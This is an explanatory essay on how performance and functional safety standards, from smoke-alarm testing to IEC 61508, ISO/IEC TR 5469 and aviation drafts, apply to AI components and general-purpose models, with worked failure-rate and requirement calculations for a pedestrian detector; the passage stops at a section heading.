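# Applying performance and safety standards to AI components and to general-purpose AI models

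## What a performance standard requires

A standard is a document that sets out what a product, such as a brake, fire alarm, lift or medical device, has to do or how its maker has to build it. *Upgraded smoke alarm performance standards (2010s)*, an explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a standard as "a set of minimum requirements for how a product should function". A performance standard sets a measurable result that the product must achieve and leaves the design to the maker.

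Manufacturers now put artificial intelligence inside products that performance and safety standards cover. A car may use a trained model to find pedestrians in a camera image, and a hospital may use one to mark tumours on a scan. In both cases the AI performs one defined function inside a larger system, and engineers can reasonably expect the same of it as of any other part. The large language models behind chatbots have no defined function. They draft letters, write code and answer questions about illness, and their developers cannot list all the uses in advance. How far the engineering approach applies to either kind of AI depends on what a performance standard contains.

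A requirement that a laboratory can test has six parts:

- the function, meaning what the product must do;
- the operating conditions under which it must do it;
- the measure, a quantity that someone can count or read off an instrument;
- the limit, the value of that quantity that separates a pass from a fail;
- the test method, in enough detail that another laboratory would get the same answer;
- the statistical confidence, meaning how many samples or trials must pass, and so how much the result reveals about the units nobody tested.

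The requirement "The alarm shall detect fires promptly" specifies only a function, so two honest laboratories could disagree about whether a given alarm complies without either being wrong.

### The six parts in a smoke alarm

UL 217, the US standard for household smoke alarms, is maintained by a private organisation, UL Standards and Engagement. It requires an alarm to sound when it meets smoke from a fire and to stay silent while somebody broils hamburgers. Staying silent matters for safety too because, as NIST explains, people who experience false alarms tend to switch the alarm off or ignore it.

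Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2022), which lists the revised clauses for the testing company's clients, illustrates the operating conditions. An alarm at its most sensitive setting must not sound falsely through ten temperature cycles between 0 °C and 49 °C, or when testers move it from air at 20 percent humidity to air at 90 percent. It must also work at 110 percent of its rated voltage.

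The main measure for smoke alarms is obscuration, the percentage of a light beam that smoke blocks over each foot of its path. Thomas Cleary of NIST describes the basic sensitivity test in *A Study on the Performance of Current Smoke Alarms* (2016). Smoke from a smouldering cotton wick circulates in a box, and the alarm must respond when obscuration is between 0.5 and 4 percent per foot. The lower limit is there because an overly sensitive alarm would go off when someone makes toast. In room-sized tests with flaming fires, the alarm must also respond within four minutes of ignition.

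The limits depend on how many people should get out alive, which someone has to decide because it cannot be measured. NIST reports that the average time available to escape a flaming house fire fell from 17 minutes in the 1970s to three, partly because homes now hold more foam padding. In a letter, staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2014) wanted new foam-fire tests with thresholds that would give occupants an escape rate of at least 80 percent. Another CPSC letter compares the proposed limits, 5 percent per foot for flaming foam and 12 percent for smouldering foam, with a NIST table of average escape rates. Under an 80 percent target, up to a fifth of occupants would not escape in time.

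The test method can look excessively exact. Cleary built a room 10.8 metres long, 6.71 wide and 3.05 high. For the flaming test, he put a foam slab measuring 43.2 by 36.8 by 7.6 centimetres on the floor, poured 5 millilitres of ethanol on one corner and lit it with a torch. The hamburgers were frozen, weighed 175 grams each, and were three-quarters lean beef and one-quarter suet. Even with this much detail, the test was not easy to copy. Cleary had no access to the patented equipment that the standard's developers had used for the smouldering fire, so he built his own and spent more than a month on trial runs to make its smoke match. The same foam gave off different smoke depending on how it smouldered.

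Statistical confidence is the weakest of the six. In the paper-fire test, all three samples must respond within four minutes. Three successes alone are weak evidence, because a model of alarm that responded only 37 percent of the time would still pass about one time in twenty. Testers can accept so few samples because they already know a lot about alarms. Units from one production line are nearly identical. Smoke thickens gradually, so an alarm that sounds at 3 percent today will probably sound near 3 percent tomorrow. The laboratory also mounts one sample with its least favourable side towards the smoke, so the test includes a hard case. Most of the confidence comes from physics and from control of the production line, and a product that lacks this support needs far more trials.

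Cleary then put 270 alarms, six units each of 45 models from seven manufacturers, through the new tests and the older smoke box. He concluded that probably no model on the market would meet the new levels. The three that came close all used photoelectric sensors, which detect smoke by its effect on light. The tests still took effect on 30 June 2024, after manufacturers had had years to redesign their alarms. A performance standard can require something that no existing product does, as long as someone can measure whether a product does it.

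### Performance, design and management standards

Ionization smoke alarms, which detect smoke by its effect on a small electric current, respond slowly to smouldering fires, and photoelectric alarms respond a little slowly to flaming ones. NIST and other fire-safety bodies therefore recommended that households install both. A rule requiring both would have been a design standard, which tells manufacturers how to build the product. Cleary preferred to put the desired performance in the standard and let manufacturers achieve it with any sensor, including ones not yet invented.

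Design standards are easier to check, because an inspector can open the case and look. A performance standard is only as good as its test, and a smoke alarm that passes the foam and hamburger tests may still do badly with another kind of fire. A management standard is further removed from the product, since it requires an organisation to follow a process for finding and reducing risks without specifying the result.

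Real standards mix these kinds of rule. The UL 217 clauses that Intertek lists include the four-minute limit alongside design rules: a mains-powered alarm must have a power-on lamp, and its wiring must run clear of moving parts and sharp projections. They also require the manufacturer to describe its quality assurance programme, which comes close to a management rule.

In *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum apply the same division to AI. They argue that design rules would require regulators to specify which algorithms developers may use and how they may train them, and that regulators will never know enough to do so. Performance standards suit AI when the problem is known, the system has a single or limited function, and outcomes can be defined and measured precisely. They add that somebody must also be able to check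 compliance, which is a separate and sometimes larger difficulty. They favour management rules for models with many functions.

### Hazard, risk and safety function

Anyone who sets a limit for a safety product needs to know which harm it is meant to reduce. Engineers define a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm, such as a saucepan of oil on a hot stove or a car closing on a person in the road. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so the same hazard can carry a large risk in one place and a negligible one in another.

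A safety function is meant to reduce the risk from a particular hazard. When a sensor in a chemical plant detects that a tank is nearly full and a valve shuts off the inflow, the shut-off is a safety function. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such functions working correctly. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* states that active systems deliver functional safety. A concrete wall around the tank also protects people, but it is passive, so its protection is not functional safety.

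With AI, it is easy to confuse what a system is for with what keeps it safe. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf illustrates the difference with an automated car. She starts from a system requirement that the car shall move into the correct lane for an upcoming turn. From this she derives a safety requirement that the car shall not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, slow or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and still cause crashes. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for often treating a system as safe because it does what they intended, when safety engineering also has to ask whether the intended behaviour could itself cause harm. Her safety requirement, unlike the system requirement, already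 contains a measure and a limit.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety in electrical and electronic systems, grades the required reliability of a safety function from 1 to 4, using safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the range of probabilities for each level and the matching reduction in risk. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* also gives the ranges for functions that work continuously, which are measured in failures per hour.

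| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Probability of failure per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 | 0.00001 to 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.000001 to 0.0000001 |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.0000001 to 0.00000001 |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.00000001 to 0.000000001 |

The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure on demand. Suppose the tank would overflow once every five years without protection, a rate of 0.2 a year, and the operator can tolerate one overflow in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. The shut-off's probability of failure on demand can then be at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005, or one failure in 2,000 demands. That is a risk reduction factor of 2,000, which falls in level 3. The level depends on the hazard and how often it arises, so nobody can work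 it out by examining the shut-off alone.

For systems in continuous or high-demand use, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) does not accept engineers' claims of a dangerous failure rate below one per billion hours.

### Random and systematic failures

Part of that probability comes from random hardware failures, which happen when parts wear out or break. No one can predict which unit will fail or when, but across thousands of units the failure rate is steady enough to measure. Under UL 217, for example, one way to get a gas sensor in a smoke alarm approved is to provide reliability data that predict no more than 2.5 failures per million hours.

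If a single part fails silently at a rate of λ per hour and is tested every T hours, its average probability of failure on demand is roughly λT/2, because a failure goes unnoticed for half the test interval on average. At 2.5 failures per million hours and one test a year (8,760 hours), this probability is about 0.011, which is within level 1. With a test every six months, the part fails just as often, but failures are found sooner, so the probability falls to about 0.0055, which is within level 2.

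A systematic failure is caused by a flaw in specification, design or training, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, a software bug in which two processes wrongly access the same data at the same moment. Software does not wear out, and testing it again next year will not reveal the bug unless the test happens to recreate those conditions. Under the definition in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces an international technical report, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can remove a systematic failure.

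Copies of a trained model tend to make the same errors. If a pedestrian detector misses people who carry open umbrellas at dusk, every car with that version of the detector will tend to miss them until the developer changes the model. Adding a second copy of the detector therefore doesn't give the protection that a second independent part would. If two gas sensors each fail on one demand in 100, independently of one another, they fail together on one in 10,000. If a detector fails on one picture in 100, two copies of it looking at the same pictures also fail together on one in 100.

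The flaw is also harder to find than an ordinary bug, because nobody wrote it. A model's designers choose how it learns, but what it learns depends largely on the data. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards report, functions of this kind depend less on a specification and more on the data that developers collect. If those data leave out an important case, the model will be wrong about it. If the case is present but rare, training on more examples of common cases can make the model less accurate on the rare one. Coglianese and Crum mention models that rely on irrelevant clues, such as a timestamp that happens to go with the right answer. Such a model can pass every test that uses data from the same source as its training data.

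Many language models choose each word partly by chance, so they can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. The odds of a bad answer depend on the model's training and settings, not on wear, and they change only when the training, the settings or the system around the model changes.

Khlaaf thinks it is misguided to try to give a trained model a failure probability. In her view, measuring software as though it failed at random is technically infeasible and draws attention away from the design flaws that cause the failures. Her objection is valid against borrowing hardware failure rates or simply multiplying probabilities together, but it seems too strong as a reason not to count failures at all. A detector that always misses the same kind of pedestrian will still miss some fraction of all pedestrians, and a tester can estimate that fraction. The fraction depends on the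 roads as well as the model, so it changes if the car moves to a rainier city, even with the same software.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508, in iTeh Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the tables of levels but distinguishes more plainly between the level that a safety function requires and the "systematic capability" that a design has achieved. Systematic capability is roughly the confidence that the design's makers have kept systematic failures out. Voting on the general part closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*.

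### AI components and general-purpose models

An AI component performs one defined function within a larger system. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and its developer supplies it without defining a single function for it. The distinction depends on whether somebody has defined a use, not on the model's size or the age of its methods. Coglianese and Crum compare general-purpose models to a Swiss army knife, and note that an owner may use the knife only to open letters.

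A pedestrian detector in an automatic braking system is an AI component. It reports where people are in a camera's pictures, and another part of the system decides whether to brake. The main hazard is a car about to hit someone, but braking hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind is also a hazard, so the detector, like the smoke alarm, must both detect real dangers and avoid false alarms. The carmaker knows which vehicle the detector will sit in, at what speeds it must work and how the brakes will respond to its output. Each of the six parts of a requirement therefore has something definite to describe, though filling them in may take a lot of work.

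Suppose a man at home late at night tells a general-purpose language model that his chest feels tight and asks whether he should worry. The hazard is easy to identify, because he may be having a heart attack and decide to go to bed. The model's function is harder to specify. Its developer supplied it for almost any use, and the next person to type the same sentence may be a nurse checking her memory or a novelist writing a scene. A standard cannot set a limit on the model's performance until somebody decides whether it should diagnose, reassure or send everyone to hospital.

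Suppose a company puts that same model into an app for adults with chest pain, and states that the app will sort each of them into "call an ambulance", "see a doctor" or "stay at home". The model is now an AI component, even though the model itself has not changed. A tester could count how many people having heart attacks the app sorts into "stay at home". Coglianese and Crum include medical advice among the narrow uses where performance standards might well apply to a model of this kind.

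A change in use can also make a requirement inadequate. In another of the paper's examples, a restaurant uses a general-purpose model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen, then lets it answer customers' questions about allergens. A requirement that covered only the orders would not protect a customer with a nut allergy who relied on those answers.

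## Placing an AI component in a system and choosing its standard

A pedestrian detector that can apply the brakes automatically needs much stronger evidence than an identical detector that only lights a warning lamp. Engineers therefore decide the component's place in the system before they set a limit for it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, gives a scheme for this. It is guidance, so no product can pass or fail it. When it came out in 2024, the established functional safety standards did not deal with AI, and some forbade it.

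### The classification in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The scheme sorts AI along two axes. The first is the usage level, which describes how closely the AI is involved in a safety function.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Can the function act on its own decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system | Yes |
| A2 | Inside the safety-related system, for example as a diagnostic | No |
| B1 | Only in development, as a tool | Yes, the function that engineers build with the tool can |
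| B2 | Only in development, as a tool | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Does not apply |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Does not apply |

At every level except D, the AI must finish learning before release.

The second axis is the technology class. Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards, such as a linear formula whose few weights an engineer has set by hand or checked. For class II, those standards provide only part of the assurance, but other known methods can supply the rest. For class III, no known methods can supply the rest. The class depends on the state of safety engineering as well as on the model, so an unchanged network can move from class III to class II if someone invents a way to verify networks of its kind.

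One component can span several classes. The C++ libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic are ordinary code and belong in class I, while the learned model that runs on them is more likely to be class II or III.

TR 5469 combines the two axes as follows.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus further requirements that suit the use | No adequate methods known at publication |
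| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

For class III, "no appropriate set of properties with related methods and techniques is known" to reduce the risk sufficiently. This applies to level C as well as A1, so neither a class III model that controls the brakes nor one that only influences a safety function from outside has an accepted route. Level D avoids the problem because the safety function does not depend on the AI.

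For the class II cells, TR 5469 leaves designers to choose the further requirements for each level with the help of its literature review, so two competent teams could choose differently. The reliability target still comes from the hazard, through the safety integrity level, rather than from either axis. It is the same whether or not the safety function uses AI.

### Four examples

The four classifications below are the author's own, not ISO's or IEC's, and another engineer could argue for different ones.

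The pedestrian detector belongs at level A1, class II. It is part of a safety function, and the car brakes without human approval. TR 5469 classifies two similar systems the same way, a camera network in a car and a warehouse robot's protective stop. On the robot, a network estimates distances from camera images. Ordinary software uses those distances to build a three-dimensional view and stops the motor if something is too close. Only the network and its distance estimates fall outside existing standards.

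The case for class II is that methods exist for each of the properties in doubt. To control the quality of training labels, for example, two people can mark every image independently while a third re-marks a random 10 percent. But TR 5469 examines only one property of each system in detail. Its class II rating therefore means that relevant methods exist, but not that anyone has shown they reduce the risk enough.

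Suppose a gas-fired industrial oven has a sensor that cuts off the fuel when it detects a leak, and an AI diagnostic model monitors the sensor's signal for signs that the sensor is failing. The model is part of the safety-related system but only reports its findings, so it is at level A2. A simple formula would be class I, and a neural network would probably be class II. If the model could shut down the oven itself, it would be at level A1. If it only helped to schedule maintenance, it would be at level C.

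The importance of the diagnostic depends on how much the engineers rely on it. Suppose the sensor, like the gas sensor in the smoke alarm, has an average probability of failure on demand of about 0.011 with one test a year. If the model finds 90 percent of the sensor's silent failures within a day, the probability falls to about 0.0011. If it finds only half, the oven will look no different, but the probability will be 0.0055, five times what the engineers had counted on.

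For the development tool, suppose a language model writes the code that shuts off the inflow to a chemical tank. The model never runs in the plant, but its code acts automatically, so the level is B1. Class II is defensible here, even though I would lean towards class III for almost any language model, because the code doesn't change while people check it, and engineers can review and test it as they would a colleague's. Similarly, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If the same model also writes the tests and nobody else checks them, the verification is no longer independent, and class III is the fairer label.

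The language model that advises a plant operator belongs at level C, class III. The operator decides what to do, and the automatic shut-off works without the model, but bad advice can still affect safety by making the tank overfill more often. TR 5469's example of level C is a change in the demand rate on a safety system.

The tank's shut-off limits overflows to one every 10,000 years only if demands on it come no more than once every five years. If bad advice raises demands to two a year, the shut-off allows an overflow every 1,000 years, even though it is just as reliable as before. Keeping the model on a separate computer would not lower it to level D, because its advice would still reach the plant through the operator. The site would have to show that the shut-off is good enough for the highest rate of demands that bad advice could cause. If the site counts the operator's response to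 an alarm as a safety measure and the model guides that response, level A2 is more accurate than level C.

### How the rest of the system changes the demands on the AI

TR 5469 favors designing a system to tolerate failures over relying only on better AI. A common way to do this is to add a monitor, which is a separate, simpler part that checks the AI component's output and can switch the system to a safe state. The AI component then doesn't have to be right every time, as long as it and the monitor are rarely wrong at the same time.

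Suppose a detector makes a dangerous error on one demand in 100, and a monitor misses one error in 100. If these failures are independent, both occur on one demand in 10,000. But suppose a tenth of the detector's errors lie in a blind spot that the monitor shares. The probability that both fail is then 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 11 in 10,000. The monitor reduces dangerous errors about ninefold instead of a hundredfold, and halving its miss rate outside the blind spot would barely help.

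*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a test of a monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Any object the detector classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres had to stay detected, with a confidence score above 0.8, in at least 90 percent of frames. In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one failure, low sun dazzled the camera and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it was tracking had disappeared without leaving the area.

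In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians, so it did not cover these cases. Yang and Wang regard this as a gap in the specification and propose a further rule that no real pedestrian may be labelled "statue". That rule can be checked in a simulator, which records what every object really is, but a monitor in a car on the road would need another source of information, such as radar.

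The monitor used less than 0.1 percent of the detector's processor time. False alarms could be a bigger problem. There were none in 100 ordinary runs, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent, or one run in 28, which would be far too high for a car that brakes hard at each alarm.

A monitor also needs a safe state to switch the system to. Yang and Wang describe three responses: stop, hand over to a backup, or carry on in a reduced way, for example at a lower speed. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it needs a backup that can fly it. Even in a car, braking is not always safe. The monitor also has to raise the alarm early enough. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, so an alarm 10 metres from an obstacle comes too late.

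Some designers give the monitor's job to a person. TR 5469 warns that this can add risk. In its example, an automated car is going slowly because there is black ice on the road, and the driver takes over without knowing why the car is so slow.

Redundancy gives the same job to more than one part. Since copies of one model share its errors, the parts need different designs, and TR 5469 suggests varying the teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors. Designers must also decide how to combine the outputs. Suppose two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100 and raise a false alarm in one empty scene in 1,000, independently of each other. If the car brakes when either detector responds, it misses one pedestrian in 10,000, but false alarms rise to about two in 1,000. If it brakes only when both respond, false alarms fall to one in a million, but misses rise to almost two in 100.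 A majority vote among three such detectors gives about three misses in 10,000 and three false alarms in a million. Both rates are lower than a single detector's, but the system then needs three detectors to be built, powered and tested.

I would not trust those figures for real detectors, because it is very doubtful that the detectors fail independently. Separate teams may train on the same public images, and low sun dazzles every camera. TR 5469 suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common cause of failure, but a simulation can only include causes that someone has thought of.

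An ordinary limiter can restrict an AI controller's outputs. For example, it might let the AI set the flow into a tank anywhere up to 40 litres a minute and block anything higher. Nobody then needs evidence about how often the AI would try to set the flow to 400 litres a minute. But a fixed limit that is safe for a half-empty tank can let a nearly full one overflow. If the valve takes 30 seconds to close, up to 20 more litres can come in, so the limiter has to start closing it while there is still room for 20 litres. Control engineers use mathematical tools called barrier functions to work out such limits for more complicated systems.

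Limits reduce the AI's performance. If they are too tight, the AI does little more than reproduce what the limiter does, and there is no reason to have the AI. Limits also help little when no output is safe in itself. A limiter can cap a flow rate, but it can't do the same for a detector that outputs "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", because either answer could be dangerous.

Separation keeps the AI from affecting the safety function, which puts the AI at level D. Designers can run the AI on its own hardware, or use software that isolates it from other programs on the same computer. TR 5469's warehouse robot keeps navigation separate from its emergency stop and speed limit, so an AI that only plans routes could make mistakes without disabling either. Extra hardware costs money, and separation gives up whatever the AI could have added to the safety function. Separation fails if the AI and the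 safety function share a power supply or a sensor. It also doesn't protect against hazards that the safety function was not designed to cover. For example, an overflow shut-off will not help if the AI orders the wrong chemical.

### What the sector standards assume about software

The choice of standard depends mostly on the industry, but the standards make different assumptions about how developers produce software.

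| Standard | Subject | How it assumes developers make software | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Safety-related systems in general | They write it from a specification | Guidance in TR 5469 |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in road vehicles | They write it from a specification | Guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 |
| ISO 21448 | Road-vehicle functions that work as designed but not well enough | No particular method | Annex on machine learning |
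| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | They train it on data | Mainly machine learning |
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | They write it from requirements and trace the code back to them | No method for trained models |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems | They train it on labelled examples before release, then stop the learning | Functions up to assurance level C |

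IEC 61508 calls for engineers to derive software requirements from a hazard, write the code, and then test each stage against the one before. A diagram of these steps forms a V, going down to the code and back up through the tests. ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars.

A carmaker with a pedestrian detector needs several of the road standards. ISO 26262 applies to malfunctions, such as a chip failure that stops the detector from working. ISO 21448 applies if the detector misses people with umbrellas at dusk even if the hardware and code work as intended. ISO/PAS 8800 covers how the training data came to contain so few umbrellas. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as covering insufficient outputs as well as systematic and hardware errors. It includes a life cycle for datasets and applies to AI in mass-produced vehicles other than mopeds.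 It gives no specific guidelines for AI software tools, so a company that uses a language model to write its braking code needs another source of guidance on that tool.

The mismatch with trained models is sharper in aviation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why structural coverage, a measure of how much of a program the tests have run, is less useful for neural networks. Low coverage in ordinary software reveals untested code, but every input to a neural network passes through all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage and reveal almost nothing.

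SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aircraft industry, are drafting ED-324/ARP6983 to fill this gap. The draft adds a second V to the usual one. The first V covers the data, the training and the checks on the trained model. The second covers the model's transfer to the aircraft's computer, where a smaller processor or different software could change the model's behaviour.

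Aviation grades functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. The draft stops at level C, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there is no agreement yet on guidance for levels A and B. They also describe a Collins Aerospace function that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has already dealt with. It suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, using a small neural network in place of a slower calculation. The function was at level D because the pilot makes the decision, and Collins and the FAA agreed case by case on what evidence would be sufficient. The network was not treated more leniently because it was only one part of a larger program.

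The FAA objects that the draft is too much a management standard and too little a performance standard, because it concentrates on how developers work instead of on the model they produce. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, calls the approach performance-based. Evidence about the development process and evidence about the model's performance both seem necessary to me, since even careful training records don't show how often a model is wrong, and tests miss errors that depend on conditions absent from the test data.

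### Status in December 2026

ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, on the same subject as TR 5469. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the German standards body's project list, the first part will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The second part will give guidance, and the third will give examples. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the second part assigns the work to a joint group of AI and functional safety experts. Voting on a committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, the latest step recorded in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. None of the three parts appears to have been published yet, so a factory engineer with a class II component still has to work from TR 5469.

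ED-324 is also still a draft. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026, with a meeting on 7 December. EUROCAE's earlier target was the end of 2025, and the presentation to the FAA gave June 2026. At the time of that presentation, the drafters were working through about 1,800 comments from a single ballot. Reports with use cases and other supporting information are due in mid-2027, so the first companies may have to apply the standard without them.

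EASA's AI rules are still proposals. EASA published the first, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it sets general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) gave 2026 as its date, but in September Ryan still described it as forthcoming.

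EASA also publishes concept papers that describe the evidence it expects from applicants until there are final rules. A proposed third issue, released in June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which a system may operate with little or no human intervention. For now, EASA handles each application individually, through special conditions that draw on the concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only applications in which no machine-learning part is at level A or B.

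## Writing a measurable requirement for an AI component

Once engineers know where an AI component sits in a system, they can work out how well it has to perform. The usual order is:

1. analyse the hazards;
2. define the safety function;
3. set the tolerable failure rate for the whole function;
4. assign the AI component its share of that rate;
5. state the operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which the system is designed to work properly;
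6. choose the measure;
7. turn the domain into requirements for the data.

The pedestrian detector can illustrate these steps, with invented numbers.

### From the hazard to the detector's share

The braking system's two main hazards are hitting a person and braking hard when nobody is in the way. For the first hazard, "the car shall brake in time to avoid hitting a pedestrian in its path if the driver has not braked" is a better safety function than "detect pedestrians", because detection alone does not protect anyone. The second hazard needs a separate limit on braking without cause.

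Suppose a driver fails to brake for a pedestrian once in 20 years of driving, and the carmaker will tolerate one resulting collision in 20,000 years of driving. The braking function may then fail in 1 of 1,000 encounters, where an encounter is an occasion when it is needed. In a country with 30 million such cars, 1,500 people would be hit every year. As with the escape rate for smoke alarms, someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

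Braking also needs a working camera, software that decides when to act, and the brakes themselves. If any of these fails, the car hits the person, so their failure rates roughly add up. If the detector gets half of the total allowed failure rate, it can miss 1 encounter in 2,000. Developers can choose a different split. For example, if the other parts together fail only once in 10,000 encounters, the detector can miss 9 in 10,000. If the developers cannot reach 1 in 2,000, they can ask for a radar as a second sensor or a lower maximum speed.

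### The operational design domain

Suppose the domain is city streets at up to 50 kilometres an hour, by day and under street lighting, in dry weather or rain. Each condition can change the requirement. On a dry road, the car can stop from 50 kilometres an hour in about 14 metres. On a wet road, it might slow at only 4 metres per second squared and need 24 metres. If the system takes half a second to react, the car travels another 7 metres before braking, so the detector has to find the person at least 31 metres away. Rain makes the person harder to see and, because the detector has to find them from farther away, smaller in the picture.

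A carmaker can leave a condition out of the domain, but the car then has to recognise that condition when it occurs. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, applies the road-vehicle standard for AI to a traffic-sign detector. In its example, ordinary software checks each camera image before the detector receives it, and can reject an image that is too dark or too noisy and trigger a safe state.

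### Choosing the measure

Developers often report the percentage of frames, or single camera images, in which a detector is right. The requirement for the pedestrian detector concerns encounters, each of which contains several frames. Suppose the car's camera captures three frames of a person, half a second apart, at distances of about 45, 38 and 31 metres. The car brakes if the detector finds the person in any of the three, and the detector misses the person in 10 percent of frames.

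If the misses are independent, the detector misses a pedestrian in all three looks in 1 encounter in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If a pedestrian missed once is missed every time, it fails in 1 encounter in 10. The table adds a case between these two, in which the detector can never detect 1 pedestrian in 100 and its misses of the others are independent from look to look.

| How the misses occur | Encounters missed | Multiple of the permitted rate |
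|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| One pedestrian in 100 always missed, the others independently | About 1 in 93 | About 21 |
| The same pedestrians in every frame | 1 in 10 | 200 |

In every row, the detector has a frame accuracy of 90 percent and fails the requirement. Real misses are likely to largely coincide, because half a second later the camera is capturing the same person in the same light. More looks don't solve this, because a detector that cannot detect people with umbrellas will miss them every time. Ten looks would miss only one pedestrian in 10 billion if the misses were independent.

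To meet the limit with three looks, the detector could miss up to 7.9 percent of frames if the misses were independent, but only 0.05 percent if they fully coincided. Converting the requirement into a frame accuracy therefore requires knowing how the misses coincide. It is better to write the requirement per encounter: within the stated domain, the detector shall find the pedestrian in at least one of the three looks in all but 1 in 2,000 encounters. Checking such a small rate takes many test encounters.

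False alarms need a similar calculation. A detector that runs every half second runs 7,200 times an hour. If it reports a nonexistent pedestrian once in 10,000 runs, the car will brake for nothing about every 83 minutes. The designers could require detections in two out of three runs before the car brakes, but the car would then miss 1 pedestrian in 36, even if misses were independent.

Hawkins derives a requirement for detecting stop signs in much the same way. A safety analysis sets how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that number by the number of signs the car should meet in that distance gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. The designers then consider the camera's frame rate, how many detections the car needs before it acts, its top speed and its worst braking performance. The component must therefore detect stop signs on the car's path in 95 percent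 of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because a car that misplaces a sign may obey one meant for another road.

Hawkins gives no figure for the permitted misses per 1,000 miles, so readers cannot check whether 95 percent is strict enough. He also does not limit how many misses may fall on the same sign. If a tester pools the frames from all signs, a detector could meet the requirement while missing one sign in 20 in every frame. The monitor rule that Yang and Wang tested avoids this because it applies to each pedestrian separately.

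The limit on false detections is ambiguous. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that it must report no stop sign in more than 99 percent of such frames, or that it must never report a nonexistent sign with more than 99 percent confidence. Under the first reading, a component processing 30 frames a second could report a nonexistent sign about every three seconds, and the rest of the system would have to filter out these false detections.

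The example then requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This single score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how well the boxes it draws overlap with the real signs. It is convenient for comparing candidate models, but it can stay the same while missed signs increase and false alarms decrease. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 warns that metrics lose information and can obscure safety problems, and suggests looking at safety-related errors separately. Hawkins recognises the difficulty. Developers must show that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements, for detection, false alarms and position, for example by converting the overlap between boxes into metres on the road. Keeping three separate limits would be simpler and would prevent a good result on one from hiding a bad result on another.

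### Turning the domain into data requirements

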